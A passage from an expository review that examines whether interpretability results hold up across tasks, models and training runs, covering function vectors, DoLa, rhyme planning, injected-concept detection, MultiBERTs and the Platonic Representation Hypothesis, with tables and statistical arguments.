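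The vectors for capitals did fail on both Mistral models, with scores of 0.03 and 0.09. But those models got only 8% right even with five worked examples in the prompt, so they had little ability for a vector to bring out. The same is true of sentiment on the base Llama, where the score stayed at 0.07 with a vector and was 0.05 with five examples and no vector. Nadaf had suggested that reversing sentiment requires too many coordinated changes for one vector. That may be right, but this result is a poor test of it because the model couldn't do the task from examples either.

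### Steering without a readable answer

In the larger study, Nadaf expected to find tasks where the logit lens could read the right answer from a middle layer but the vector failed to steer the model. He found only three such cases among 72 combinations of task and model. It was more common for the vector to steer the model when the logit lens couldn't read the answer. For capital cities on the base Llama, the best vector reached 88% accuracy, but the right answer was among the logit lens's top ten tokens no more than 5.6% of the time at any layer.

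It is unclear how much more common it is for steering to work where the logit lens fails, because one table in the paper lists 10 such combinations and another implies 14. One of the 10 is the category task on the base Llama, where the average accuracy of 0.085 is below the paper's cutoff. It seems to be included because its best template reached 0.40.

Information can be present even when the logit lens fails to find it. Nadaf trained small neural networks to read the answers, and they succeeded in five of the 10 combinations. He compared each network with one trained on shuffled answers, to check that it had learned more than which answers are common. For object colours, the networks had the right colour in their top ten guesses at least 82% of the time, but those trained on shuffled answers did even better, because the task has only about eight colours.

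### When the groups hide a third variable

Some correlations found in pooled data also hold within groups. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility? (2025)* examined whether SAEs with more interpretable dictionary items are also better for steering. The pooled rank correlation was about 0.30, and the average within matched groups of SAEs was still about 0.25, so pooling did not create this weak relationship.

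A relationship that passes such a check can still be caused by a third variable that differs between members of the same group. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found, much as Braun did, that steering works better when the activations for two behaviours are well separated. It warns that an unknown third variable might cause both the separation and the steering success.

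In October 2026, Wang, Bau and Wallace identified such a variable in their own data in *How to Train Your Model Organism*. A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a known behaviour so that they can test whether interpretability tools find it. The team used 80 small models from an earlier project called Pando. Each gives a yes-or-no recommendation on buying a car by following a hidden decision tree, a sequence of up to four questions about details such as the car's price or year.

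To test a tool, the team gave a language model ten of the organism's decisions and the tool's output, and asked it to work out the rule. A second language model then used the inferred rule to predict the organism's answers on 90 other cars. More accurate predictions mean the tool helped recover more of the rule.

Organisms that had kept more of their general knowledge and chat ability appeared easier to interpret. The rank correlations between these abilities and rule recovery ranged from 0.26 to 0.42, even after the team adjusted for decision tree depth. These correlations could suggest that tools work better on models that training has not damaged.

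But the correlation was just as strong for a baseline that was included among the tools but supplied no output. With this baseline, the language model saw only the ten decisions, which followed the hidden rule regardless of the organism's other abilities, so damage to the organism could not have affected the result.

The missing variable was the rule's actual complexity. Adjusting for depth treated all three-level trees as equally hard, but the answers at the ends of the trees were random, so some questions made no difference. One three-level tree reduced to "yes if the car is used", and every tool recovered it perfectly. Another depended on the brand, the number of seats and the price, and average recovery was only 0.63.

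As a better measure of simplicity, the team calculated how accurately the best rule using only one property of the car could reproduce each organism's decisions. A single property was enough for all 20 trees of depth one, 10 of depth two, two of depth three and none of depth four. Among organisms of the same depth, simpler rules correlated with better recovery (rank correlations of 0.46 to 0.78), general knowledge (0.36) and chat ability (0.34). Simple rules are easier to guess, and training on them seems to damage the model less. Once the team adjusted for simplicity, the correlations between ability and recovery fell towards zero, and none was significant after correction for multiple tests.

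The paper's main analysis avoids much of this problem by comparing each organism with a retrained version that follows the same rule. Wang, Bau and Wallace checked whether the organisms whose abilities improved most also became easier to interpret. With the logit lens, these organisms did become easier to interpret, and changes in four measures of quality explained 25% of the variance in the change in recovery beyond what tree depth explained, compared with 1% for the baseline without a tool.

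The team says that a fixed property of the rule can't affect this comparison, which is true if rule difficulty has the same effect in both versions of an organism. The effect might differ, because deeper trees did more damage in the original training and often needed stronger settings in the retraining. Adding rule simplicity to the analysis of changes would test whether it does.

The same paper also includes results that no single correlation would summarize fairly. The team trained 163 versions of a Llama model, each to have one of three medical biases, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. They read the models' activations with the Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens, and counted how many of the words it produced were relevant to the bias. Among models with the race bias, chat ability had a rank correlation of +0.29 with the number of relevant words. The correlation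 was −0.40 for the gender bias and −0.49 for the age bias. A pooled figure would depend partly on how many models of each kind the team trained.

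## Findings from a few models or a single training run

A result that holds within every task may still hold in only one model. Nadaf's vectors for capitalizing words worked on Llama but failed on Mistral. Models differ in size, training data and architecture, and even two models with the same design and data start training from different random numbers.

### Contrasting layers to favour facts

DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", is a method for making a language model more truthful without retraining it. Chuang and colleagues, who introduced it, assumed that factual knowledge enters a model's predictions mainly in the later layers. If so, a token whose probability rises steeply between an early layer and the last one is more likely to be right. For each new token, DoLa takes three steps:

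- Apply the logit lens to several earlier layers, so that each has its own probabilities for the next token, as the last layer does.
- Select the earlier layer whose probabilities differ most from those of the last layer.
- Drop every token that the last layer finds unlikely, and score the others:

score = log(probability at the last layer / probability at the earlier layer)

Suppose a model is completing "The capital of Australia is". Between an earlier layer and the last layer, the probability of "Sydney" rises from 20% to 40%, and the probability of "Canberra" rises from 3% to 30%. The model on its own would answer "Sydney", but DoLa picks "Canberra" because its probability grew tenfold while that of "Sydney" only doubled.

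Chuang and colleagues reported DoLa results only for the first generation of Llama models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested DoLa on ten models from seven families, using TruthfulQA and a test in which the model must prefer the true continuation of a news text. For each model, they tried a range of layers and a range of cutoffs for excluding unlikely tokens, and reported the best result, a choice that favours DoLa.

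Da Silva and colleagues also corrected the scoring. The usual score for an answer of several tokens is the sum of the logarithms of the tokens' probabilities. These logarithms are never positive, so an extra token can't raise the total. Chuang and colleagues instead added up DoLa's scores, which can be positive. An answer of five tokens scoring 0.5 each would therefore beat one of two tokens scoring 1 each, just because it is longer. Da Silva and colleagues first converted the scores back into probabilities. On TruthfulQA, Llama 1 put 41% of its probability on right answers without DoLa, 64% with DoLa and the original scoring, and 52% with DoLa and the corrected scoring.

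The table compares each model without and with DoLa, in percent, using the corrected scoring:

| Model | TruthfulQA: right answer ranked first | TruthfulQA: probability on right answers | News continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, 7B | 26 → 32 | 41 → 52 | 58 → 63 |
| Pythia, 6.9B | 23 → 26 | 37 → 52 | 51 → 48 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 29 → 29 | 43 → 44 | 72 → 73 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 32 → 32 | 49 → 49 | 76 → 76 |
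| Mistral, 7B | 32 → 32 | 48 → 48 | 76 → 76 |
| OLMo, 7B | 25 → 25 | 40 → 40 | 67 → 67 |
| Qwen 2, 7B | 39 → 37 | 58 → 51 | 69 → 68 |
| Llama 2, 70B | 37 → 34 | 54 → 54 | 83 → 82 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 35 → 35 | 56 → 56 | 85 → 86 |
| Qwen 2, 72B | 44 → 39 | 63 → 46 | 82 → 82 |

Half of DoLa's original 23-point gain in probability on Llama 1 came from a scoring error. The larger study adds other models and narrows the finding. DoLa helps Llama 1 on both tests and Pythia on one, has almost no effect on most of the other models, and makes both Qwen models worse on TruthfulQA.

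Da Silva and colleagues blame the assumption that factual knowledge builds up gradually from layer to layer. When they tracked the probabilities of right and wrong answers through the layers on TruthfulQA, both stayed low and then jumped at the same layer. Comparison with an early layer therefore does little to identify the right answer. This doesn't explain why Llama 1 and Pythia benefit. They are among the weakest models in the table, but low starting scores alone don't explain their gains, since OLMo starts about as low and gains nothing.

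### Function vectors on 36 models

The same study tested function vectors on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It also tested task vectors, a simpler, related method from Hendel and colleagues (2023). To make a task vector, a researcher runs a prompt with worked examples and records the whole residual stream at the last token in one layer. The researcher then runs a prompt without examples and replaces the residual stream at that layer with the task vector, whereas a function vector is added to the existing residual stream.

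The team used 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translation to and from four languages. As a yardstick they took each model's accuracy with five worked examples in the prompt. If a model gets 80% of antonyms right with examples and 60% with a vector, the vector recovers 75% of its performance. The table gives the share of model–task combinations in which the vector, at its best layer, recovered at least a given part:

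| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The default settings follow the original work closely. To find the best settings, the team tried eight different numbers of attention heads, from 2 to 1,024, and eight strengths, from 0.5 to 64. They kept the highest score across all these settings and all layers, with only 50 test words per task, so some of the improvement in the second row is luck. The true figures probably lie between the first two rows.

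Da Silva and colleagues conclude that the methods rest on flawed assumptions. Function vectors assume that a few heads carry the task, as the top ten did in GPT-J. In one 7-billion-parameter version of Mistral, the vector for capital cities had no effect until it included 128 heads, about a tenth of the total, and it kept improving up to 512. Translation from English also needed more heads than translation into English. Both methods assume that the vector will have an effect at some layer, but the best layer varied widely between models and tasks, and in some models the vector had no effect at any layer.

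It is fair to call these assumptions "flawed" as general claims. The methods themselves look weaker than before but still work to some extent. Even the default function vectors recovered half the performance in almost half of the combinations, and task vectors worked decently on all seven tested models with at least 13 billion parameters.

It is still unclear why seemingly similar models respond so differently. The team compared numbers of layers and heads, vocabulary sizes, activation functions and other design choices and found no pattern, so a researcher can't predict from a model's specifications whether a vector will work on it. They suspected that a second stage of training on cleaner text might produce the sudden jump that makes DoLa fail. But in OLMo, the only model whose developers had released checkpoints from both stages, the jump appeared early in the first stage. Further training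 to follow instructions improved function vectors on average and made task vectors worse.

### Planning a rhyme

Some findings come from models whose internals outsiders can't inspect. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. In an example Anthropic published, the first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model ends the second line with "rabbit". The model could look for a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line, or it could choose "rabbit" in advance and write towards it.

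The team found evidence of planning at the newline, the token that ends the first line. Dictionary items for "rabbit" and "habit" were active there before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers then suppressed these items and switched on one for "green", at one position after another, which changed the last word only when done at the newline. In a separate test on 25 poems, switching on an item for a new word made the line end in that word 70% of the time. They found items for planned words in only about half of the poems.

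Jacopin tested how far this extends to four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters in *Planning or Improvisation?* (September 2026). Lindsey and colleagues had used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that describes what a model's neurons do in terms of dictionary items. Jacopin used six open transcoders with far fewer items, in seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme.

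The new curves looked like the original figure. In all seven combinations, the intervention had an effect at only one position. In six of them, that position was the last token of the prompt, right before the rhyming word, and in the seventh it was the token before that. An intervention there can raise the probability of the next word without the model having a plan. Random directions also had their largest effect at the last token, so the single peak is partly a property of the method. Even at the peak, the injected word reached a substantial probability in only two combinations, 0.48 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.85 in Llama 3.2 1B. In the other five, it never exceeded 0.01.

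These prompts stopped just before the rhyme, so the model had nothing left to plan. Jacopin therefore also intervened at the newline and let models write the whole line. With one Gemma transcoder, the injected word "around" became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples but did not change the rhyme at the end. Across four combinations and 8,640 lines, no condition reliably shifted the rhyme.

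The transcoders might still have missed a plan. Jacopin looked for features that make a rhyming word more likely, while Lindsey and colleagues traced backwards from the word the model wrote, so the two searches may find different features. Activation patching avoids this problem because it doesn't need a dictionary of features. Jacopin wrote pairs of poems for Gemma 2 2B that differed only in the rhyming word before the newline, then copied the newline's residual stream from one poem into the other at every layer. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch. The difference isn't statistically significant, and the test could have detected a switching rate of 1.4%.

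Jacopin concludes that he reproduced the figure's shape but not its mechanism. He rightly declines to call this a refutation, because the original claim was about Claude 3.5 Haiku, which he assumes is hundreds of times larger than his models. Haiku may plan its rhymes even if no model below 3 billion parameters does. The null result does rule out the idea that every language model able to rhyme plans its rhymes, which the original report never proved.

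### The same rhyme in larger models

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used patching on 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They took five pairs of first lines, such as one ending in "fright" and one ending in "fear", and sampled 20 second lines for each. The table shows how often the rhyme switched when they patched every layer at one position:

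| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 75% | 2% |

The ten smaller models not shown had rates of 0% to 7% at the newline. One of the 14 open models therefore resembles Haiku in this respect, so the original finding is not unique to Claude. Size alone can't explain the effect, since Llama 3.1 has more than twice as many parameters as the largest Gemma and doesn't show it.

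Probes would have suggested a different answer, because they could read the coming rhyme from the newline in the largest model of each family, including the Qwen and Llama models that did not use it there. In Gemma 3 27B, Ma and Rui traced the effect to five attention heads that carry information about the rhyme from the last word to the newline. Patching only that route switched the rhyme 57% of the time. These percentages are imprecise because they come from only five pairs of lines, and at the best single layer the rate ranged from 40% for one pair to 90% for another. Still, error could not plausibly explain the difference between 67% and the 12-billion-parameter version's 0%.

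Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a much broader conclusion in *What's the plan?*, calling implicit planning "a universal mechanism" based on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each model, they chose the layer and position where a steering vector changed the rhyme most. The position could be either the last word of the first line or the newline. Steering at the last word can make the model treat "fright" as "fear", which would change the rhyme even if the model looked back at that word only when it needed a rhyme. Success at that position is therefore weak evidence of planning.

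Another of their tests is better evidence. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model fill in the missing word. In every model, the new word fitted the original rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the rest of the second line had led up to that rhyme. Some of this effect could come from the poem's subject, because a line about darkness is likely to end in "night" even if the model didn't plan the rhyme.

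Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set a stricter standard in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They count a model as planning only if it represents a future word and that representation both causes the word to appear and shapes the words before it. They tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has to write "an" before it can write "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model usually wrote "an", and suppressing its dictionary items for "accountant" made it less likely to do so. On couplets, steering could change the rhyme in the larger models, but the words before it fit the new rhyme no better than those in the original line did. These models appear to plan a word or two ahead, but seldom a whole line.

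Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as planning. The evidence indicates that several models plan over short distances, and that Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 3 27B select the rhyme at the newline.

### Noticing an injected concept

The second finding from Claude comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, in which Lindsey (2026) tested whether a model can notice that someone has altered its activations. He made a vector for each of 50 words by recording the activations for a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. He then told the model that a researcher might inject a thought, added the vector to its activations, and asked whether it detected one. To pass, the model had to answer coherently, say yes, name the concept, and report the injection before mentioning the concept. Without the last condition,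 the model could infer the injection from its own text.

Lindsey tested whether nine regular Claude models and some variants could detect a concept injected into their activations. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 passed about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the regular models reported one. All the models were from Anthropic, but the abstract concludes that "current language models possess some functional introspective awareness". It adds that this ability is highly unreliable.

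A forum post reports an attempt to repeat this on Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open Llama model. The researcher injected two concepts, love and capital letters, at five strengths, mostly at layer 84 of 126, two thirds of the way through the model, where injection had worked best in Claude. None of 400 trials passed, and there were no false alarms in 80 trials without an injection. At low strengths the model's text made sense but did not mention the concept, and at high strengths the model named the concept, but its text was gibberish. Tests at layers 70, 90 and 100 also failed. The researcher tentatively concludes that the ability comes from how Anthropic trains its largest models.

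Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, got a partial result from the same Llama model. They used 821 concepts, including all 50 of the originals, and also tested Qwen3-235B. Their rates leave out garbled and irrelevant replies:

| Model | Says it detects an injection, lowest to highest layer | Names the right concept, lowest to highest layer |
|---|---|---|
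| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7% | 0.7% to 12.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6% to 53.9% | 1.3% to 13.9% |

Neither model reported an injection when there was none. Llama's detection and naming rates were both highest at layer 30, about a quarter of the way through the model. Its detection rate was lowest at layer 70 and its naming rate at layer 80, close to where the forum researcher had looked. At a naming rate of 0.7%, 400 trials would produce about three successes on average and none about 6% of the time, and the forum test had the extra condition on timing. The two studies therefore conflict much less than their headlines suggest. The forum researcher had copied the depth that works in Claude, but the best layer for an intervention differs between models, as it did for function vectors.

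The test also covered only two concepts. A 20% success rate could mean that every concept works a fifth of the time, or that a fifth of the concepts work every time. In the second case, two concepts chosen at random would both fail 64% of the time, regardless of the number of trials. Love and capital letters had worked in Claude, but they may not work in Llama. The researcher also ran a compressed version of the model, which might have affected the result.

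### Detecting without identifying

Lederman and Mahowald argue that these models detect that something is unusual without identifying it. Whatever concept the researchers injected, 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. When the researchers stopped injecting the vector as Qwen began to answer, Qwen detected injections about as often, but at the later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. The vector may just make the right word more likely while the model is answering.

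Some of the apparent detection may also reflect a general tendency to answer yes. At many layers, Qwen was just as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even at a layer and strength where this was rare, it claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of its usable replies. At the layers the team judged reliable, detection of real injections was more frequent than any such false claim, so the team concludes that some of the detection is genuine. They ran most of these controls on Qwen, so the evidence for Llama is more limited.

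*Latent Introspection* (2026) offers evidence that models do have some access to what was injected. In its protocol for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the injection ends before the question, and the model then picks the concept from a shuffled list by giving its number. Pushing the model towards the word "bread" would not help it to say "4", but its choices still carried information about the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald reply that a trace of the injection may persist without the model recognising it as one.

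Even a model that detected every injection might not be representing its own state. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises the mpossibility that it merely reacts to an irregularity and reports it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a study in which light additional training raised detection to as much as 95.5%. This shows that a model can learn to detect injections, but it is little evidence of what the model could do before the training.

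Nobody outside Anthropic can run the experiment on Claude Opus, so the finding about that model has not been contradicted. The broader claim about current language models is now narrower. At least two large open models can detect some injections, but they are much less reliable at identifying what was injected.

### Twenty-five copies of BERT

A finding can also fail to hold in a second training run of the same model. If neuron 221 responds to songs in one run of BERT, for example, there is no particular reason to expect it to do so in another.

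Google released a single training run of each standard version of BERT, so much of the research on BERT describes one run. Sellam and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained the base version 25 times with settings similar to the original's, changing only the initial weights and the order of the data between runs. They also released 140 checkpoints from partway through training.

They then trained copies of these models further on standard language tasks and checked how often two copies gave the same answer. On most tasks, copies agreed on over 90% of ordinary test questions, and agreement was only one or two percentage points lower when the copies came from different runs of BERT. The gap was larger on trick questions where shared words suggest the wrong answer, such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". Copies from the same run agreed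 on 88% of these questions, and copies from different runs agreed on 82%. Two runs can therefore give similar answers on a standard benchmark even when they have learned somewhat different rules.

Gender bias also varied between runs. The team measured how closely a system's choice of who "she" or "he" refers to tracks the share of women in an occupation, and whether extra training on text with swapped genders weakens that link. With one run, a researcher can't tell whether a change comes from the extra training or from peculiarities of that run. Sellam and colleagues therefore estimated uncertainty by resampling runs and test questions together. This treats the training run as a unit of evidence, just as the task had to be one for Nadaf's correlations.

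These results are about behaviour, so they don't show how much the models' internal mechanisms differ. Some mechanisms do recur, such as the heads in Pythia models that attend to the previous token. Interpretability tools can also add randomness, because two SAEs trained on the same model from different seeds may learn different features.

### Does BERT contain a pipeline?

Before neural networks became standard, language software usually worked in stages. It labelled each word's part of speech, worked out the sentence's grammar, found the names, determined who did what to whom, and then decided which expressions referred to the same thing. Tenney, Das and Pavlick reported in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) that BERT's layers follow this order.

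They trained probes for each stage, giving them first only the input layer, then the first layer as well, then the second, and so on. The gain at a layer is the improvement in the probe's score when that layer becomes available. They summarized the gains as an average:

expected layer = sum of (layer number × gain at that layer) / sum of all gains

In the 24-layer version of BERT, the expected layer was 3.4 for parts of speech and 9.5 for expressions that refer to the same thing. The other pipeline stages fell between them, roughly in the traditional order.

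An average can make two tasks look like successive stages when they use the same layers. Suppose a probe for one task gains 8 points at layer 1 and 2 points at layer 11, while a probe for another gains 5 points at each. The expected layers, which are averages weighted by these gains, are 3 and 6, although neither task gains anything between layers 1 and 11. Tenney and colleagues themselves reported that information about meaning was spread over much of the network, while information about grammar was more concentrated. They also described cases in which an early decision changed in BERT's later layers, which would not happen in a strict pipeline.

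Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined this work and a related study by Jawahar and colleagues, and concluded that the evidence did not support a clean separation of BERT's layers into stages. Their new probe, GridLoc, accounts for a token's position in the sentence as well as the layer. They also used it to examine how the results change across training rounds and random seeds. They found stronger regularities than the order of the layers and argued that depth may be the wrong way to describe how BERT organises language.

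This weakens the pipeline claim, but Niu and colleagues also changed the probe and the question, so the new seeds alone may not explain the different result. They did not show that BERT works in another fixed order. Both papers are compatible with a modest tendency for parts of speech to become readable before references between expressions. Using the same probes and the same average on all 25 MultiBERTs runs would test the original result more directly.

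### How many exceptions could remain

If all 25 runs gave the same order, some other runs might still differ. Suppose a share *p* of all models are exceptions to a finding. A random sample of *n* models then contains no exceptions with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the largest share that is still compatible with the sample at 95% confidence:

largest share of exceptions = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

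| Models tested, all of which show the finding | Largest share of exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 36 | 8% |
| 59 | 5% |

A finding that holds in six out of six models could still fail in more than a third of all models. When a finding holds in all *n* models of a larger sample, the share of models in which it could fail is about 3 divided by *n*. The formula also works for seeds, but testing 25 seeds of BERT only limits how often the finding could fail in further runs of BERT.

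It applies only if the sample contains no exceptions. DoLa clearly improved TruthfulQA scores in two of ten models. If those models are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the share that benefit is about 3% to 56%. Ma and Rui found that one of 14 models commits to the rhyme at the newline, which gives an interval of 0.2% to 34%. Such wide intervals are another reason a null result in a few models can't show that a mechanism is rare.

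Even these limits are too low, because models are related. Models in the same family share a design and much of their training data, and a tuned model usually keeps most of what its base model learned. Nadaf's six models were three base models and their tuned versions. If each pair always behaved alike, the effective sample would be three models, and the limit would rise from 39% to 63%.

The formula for the effective number of task pairs also gives a rough correction here. The 36 models of Da Silva and colleagues come from 14 families, or about 2.6 models per family. With a similarity of 0.5 within families, they count as about 20 independent models. If a finding had held in all 36, the limit would then be about 14% instead of 8%. It would be 19% if the models within each family were identical. But models in the same family can differ. Ma and Rui's result for the largest of four Gemma 3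 models could not have been predicted from the three smaller ones.

The formula also assumes that researchers draw models at random from the population they want to describe. In practice they use open-weight models that fit on their hardware, so the resulting limit doesn't apply to closed or future models, however many models they test.

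## Similarity between vision and language models as the sample grows

Testing more models shows how widely a finding holds, and using more data usually does too. But for some statistics, a larger sample changes what the number measures, so a fall in the number can mean several things. A dispute about the similarity between vision and language models depended on such a statistic.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

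Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of real things. On this view, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same events, and a good enough model of either will end up representing the events themselves.

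"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect models' representations to converge. Fewer representations work for a model that has to solve many tasks, larger models are better at finding the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions. The paper also proves convergence for certain learners in an idealized world where every observation captures an event completely. It acknowledges that real photographs and captions don't capture everything. For example, no photograph expresses "I believe in the freedom of speech".

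Their main evidence comes from 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. A vision model turns each image into a vector, and a language model does the same with each caption. The two kinds of vector have different lengths and can't be compared directly, so Huh and colleagues compared neighbours instead. For each item, they listed the *k* items whose images are nearest according to the vision model and the *k* items whose captions are nearest according to the language model:

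mutual nearest-neighbour score = average over all items of (number of items on both lists / *k*)

Suppose *k* is 2 and one item is a photo of a beagle on a beach. The nearest images show a labrador on a beach and a surfer, while the nearest captions describe the labrador and a sleeping cat. Only the labrador is on both lists, so this item scores 1/2. If the other four items in the collection score 1, 1/2, 0 and 0, the overall score is 0.4.

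With *k* set to 10, language models that were better at predicting text had neighbours more like those of vision models. The highest score was about 0.16, well above the 0.01 or so expected if captions were matched at random, which is *k* / (*n* − 1) for a collection of *n* items. The score was still far below the maximum of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap is noise or a major difference between the models.

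### From a thousand pairs to 15 million

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept the 1,024 original items but drew their neighbours from much larger collections, up to 15 million image–caption pairs from the web. They mainly used DINOv2, a vision model from Meta, and OpenLlama, a language model with 3 billion parameters. With 10 neighbours, the score fell from 0.135 in the original collection to 0.008 among 15 million pairs, and with one neighbour, from 0.058 to 0.001. The team had removed duplicates first, but most of the example matches that remained in the largest collections were near-duplicates the filter had missed, such as the same picture shifted by a few pixels.

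The score falls, even though the models are unchanged, because ten neighbours are a smaller share of a larger collection. They are the nearest 1% of 1,024 pairs, but the nearest 0.00007% of 15 million. In a small collection, the only items similar to a photo of a car may be a few other vehicles, so both models list those. In a large one, the nearest image may be another car photographed from the same angle, and the nearest caption may name the same make of car. Both are sensible neighbours, but they belong to different pairs. When Koepke and colleagues let *k* grow with the collection so that it always covered the nearest 1%, or 150,000 neighbours at 15 million pairs, the score was stable.

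Subtracting the chance level doesn't remove this problem, because chance is already negligible in a large collection. The ratio of agreement to chance even rises, from about 14 in the original collection to about 12,000 among 15 million pairs. Koepke and colleagues give the second ratio as about 800, which would fit a chance level for 1 million pairs. They argue that such ratios are irrelevant, because two identical representations would have the same neighbours at every scale.

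As the Wikipedia collection grew to 1 million, pairs of models of the same modality lost at most half their single-neighbour score, while the vision–language score fell by a factor of about 50. The score stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 for two sizes of OpenLlama, and between 0.35 and 0.45 for two sizes of DINOv2.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found the same pattern in sets of 256 to 16,384 photographs from COCO, a standard collection with human captions. With 10 neighbours, the median score of 15 vision–language pairs fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The typical loss for each doubling of the collection depended on the kind of pair:

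| Pair | Loss per doubling |
|---|---|
| Two training runs of the same small language model | under 1% |
| Two vision models | about 14% |
| A vision model and a language model | about 33% |
| Chance | 50% |

They also proved a theorem that explains the fall. In the vision model, a boundary around a photo just encloses its ten nearest neighbours. The language model's list differs only if some of these items fall outside its own boundary and other items fall inside. On average, the share of neighbours replaced is roughly the expected number of such crossings divided by *k*, the number of neighbours. In a larger collection, the boundary is closer to the photo, so a smaller difference between the models' distances can move an item across it.

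Shi and colleagues conclude that the fall comes at least partly from this change of scale, which is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' conclusion. A falling score alone doesn't show that two models disagree more than the original study suggested, because the scores from smaller and larger samples measure similarity at different scales. But the steepness of the fall does reflect how similar the two models are at fine scales, and vision and language models have much less in common at those scales than two vision models do.

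Koepke and colleagues also tested several mundane explanations for the fall in scores. Scores fell even when they chose the best layers again at each size, and when they used larger models or models from other families. They then had a Gemini model describe all 1 million Wikipedia images in about 500 words each. These descriptions raised the scores, but the scores still fell as the collection grew. Smaller tests with video and audio, on up to 100,000 items, showed the same decline.

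### Correcting for width and depth

A second criticism concerns measures that compare the whole arrangement of the data instead of each item's neighbours. The most common is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of items in one model with those in the other. CKA is 1 when the two sets of similarities match up to a constant factor.

CKA also depends on sample size, but for a different reason. With randomly matched items, its expected value is

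chance level of CKA = √(effective dimensions of model A × effective dimensions of model B) / (*n* − 1)

where the effective dimensions are, roughly, the number of independent directions in which the activations vary. If both models have 100, the chance level is about 0.10 with 1,024 items and 0.001 with 100,000. If both have 400, it is about 0.39 with 1,024 items. Larger models often have wider activations, so their scores can rise without any real increase in similarity. Here the question stays the same as the sample grows, and only the baseline moves.

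*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified this problem and a related one with model depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest similarity score. Deeper models have more layer pairs, so a high score is more likely to occur by chance.

To correct for both, they shuffled the captions 200 times and repeated the whole analysis each time, including the search over layers. The top 5% of the resulting scores set a threshold:

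corrected score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold), or 0 if the observed score is below the threshold

Suppose a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.10, and a large model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.30. The corrected scores are 0.33 and 0.29, so the large model no longer looks more similar to the vision model.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 items and 10 neighbours as in the original study. The correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA score fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation between capability and the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which models converge on which items are near each other but not on the overall geometry.

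Koepke and colleagues reply that the neighbour score in this study is hardly local. It uses the ten nearest neighbours out of 1,024, again about 1% of the sample, so the agreement that remains after the correction may mostly reflect broad categories. They found that agreement collapses in truly small neighbourhoods.

Shi and colleagues question the other half of the result, that the trend in CKA disappears. The threshold depends mostly on the pair of layers with the highest chance level, even if a different pair gives the best match. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correction changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. In the Pythia family, the correlation only fell from 0.93 to 0.89. When the team compared fixed layers, either in the middle or at the end of the models, the trend kept its sign after correction in all four families tested. However, two of these families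 had only three sizes each, which is too few to establish a trend. It is therefore still unclear whether the overall geometry converges.

Koepke and colleagues also found that vision and language models agree to some extent about differences within a category, as well as between categories, although they seldom give an image the same few nearest neighbours. On ImageNet, the researchers computed the rank correlation between a vision model's distances for pairs of images and a language model's distances for long generated descriptions of those images. For distances between the average positions of categories such as dogs and boats, the correlation was 0.79, which is 84% of the same-modality level (0.94, for the least similar pair of vision models). For distances between images within one category, vision–language pairs reached a similar 77–85% of the same-modality level. The figure was lowest,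 at 51–58%, when all distances were ranked together.

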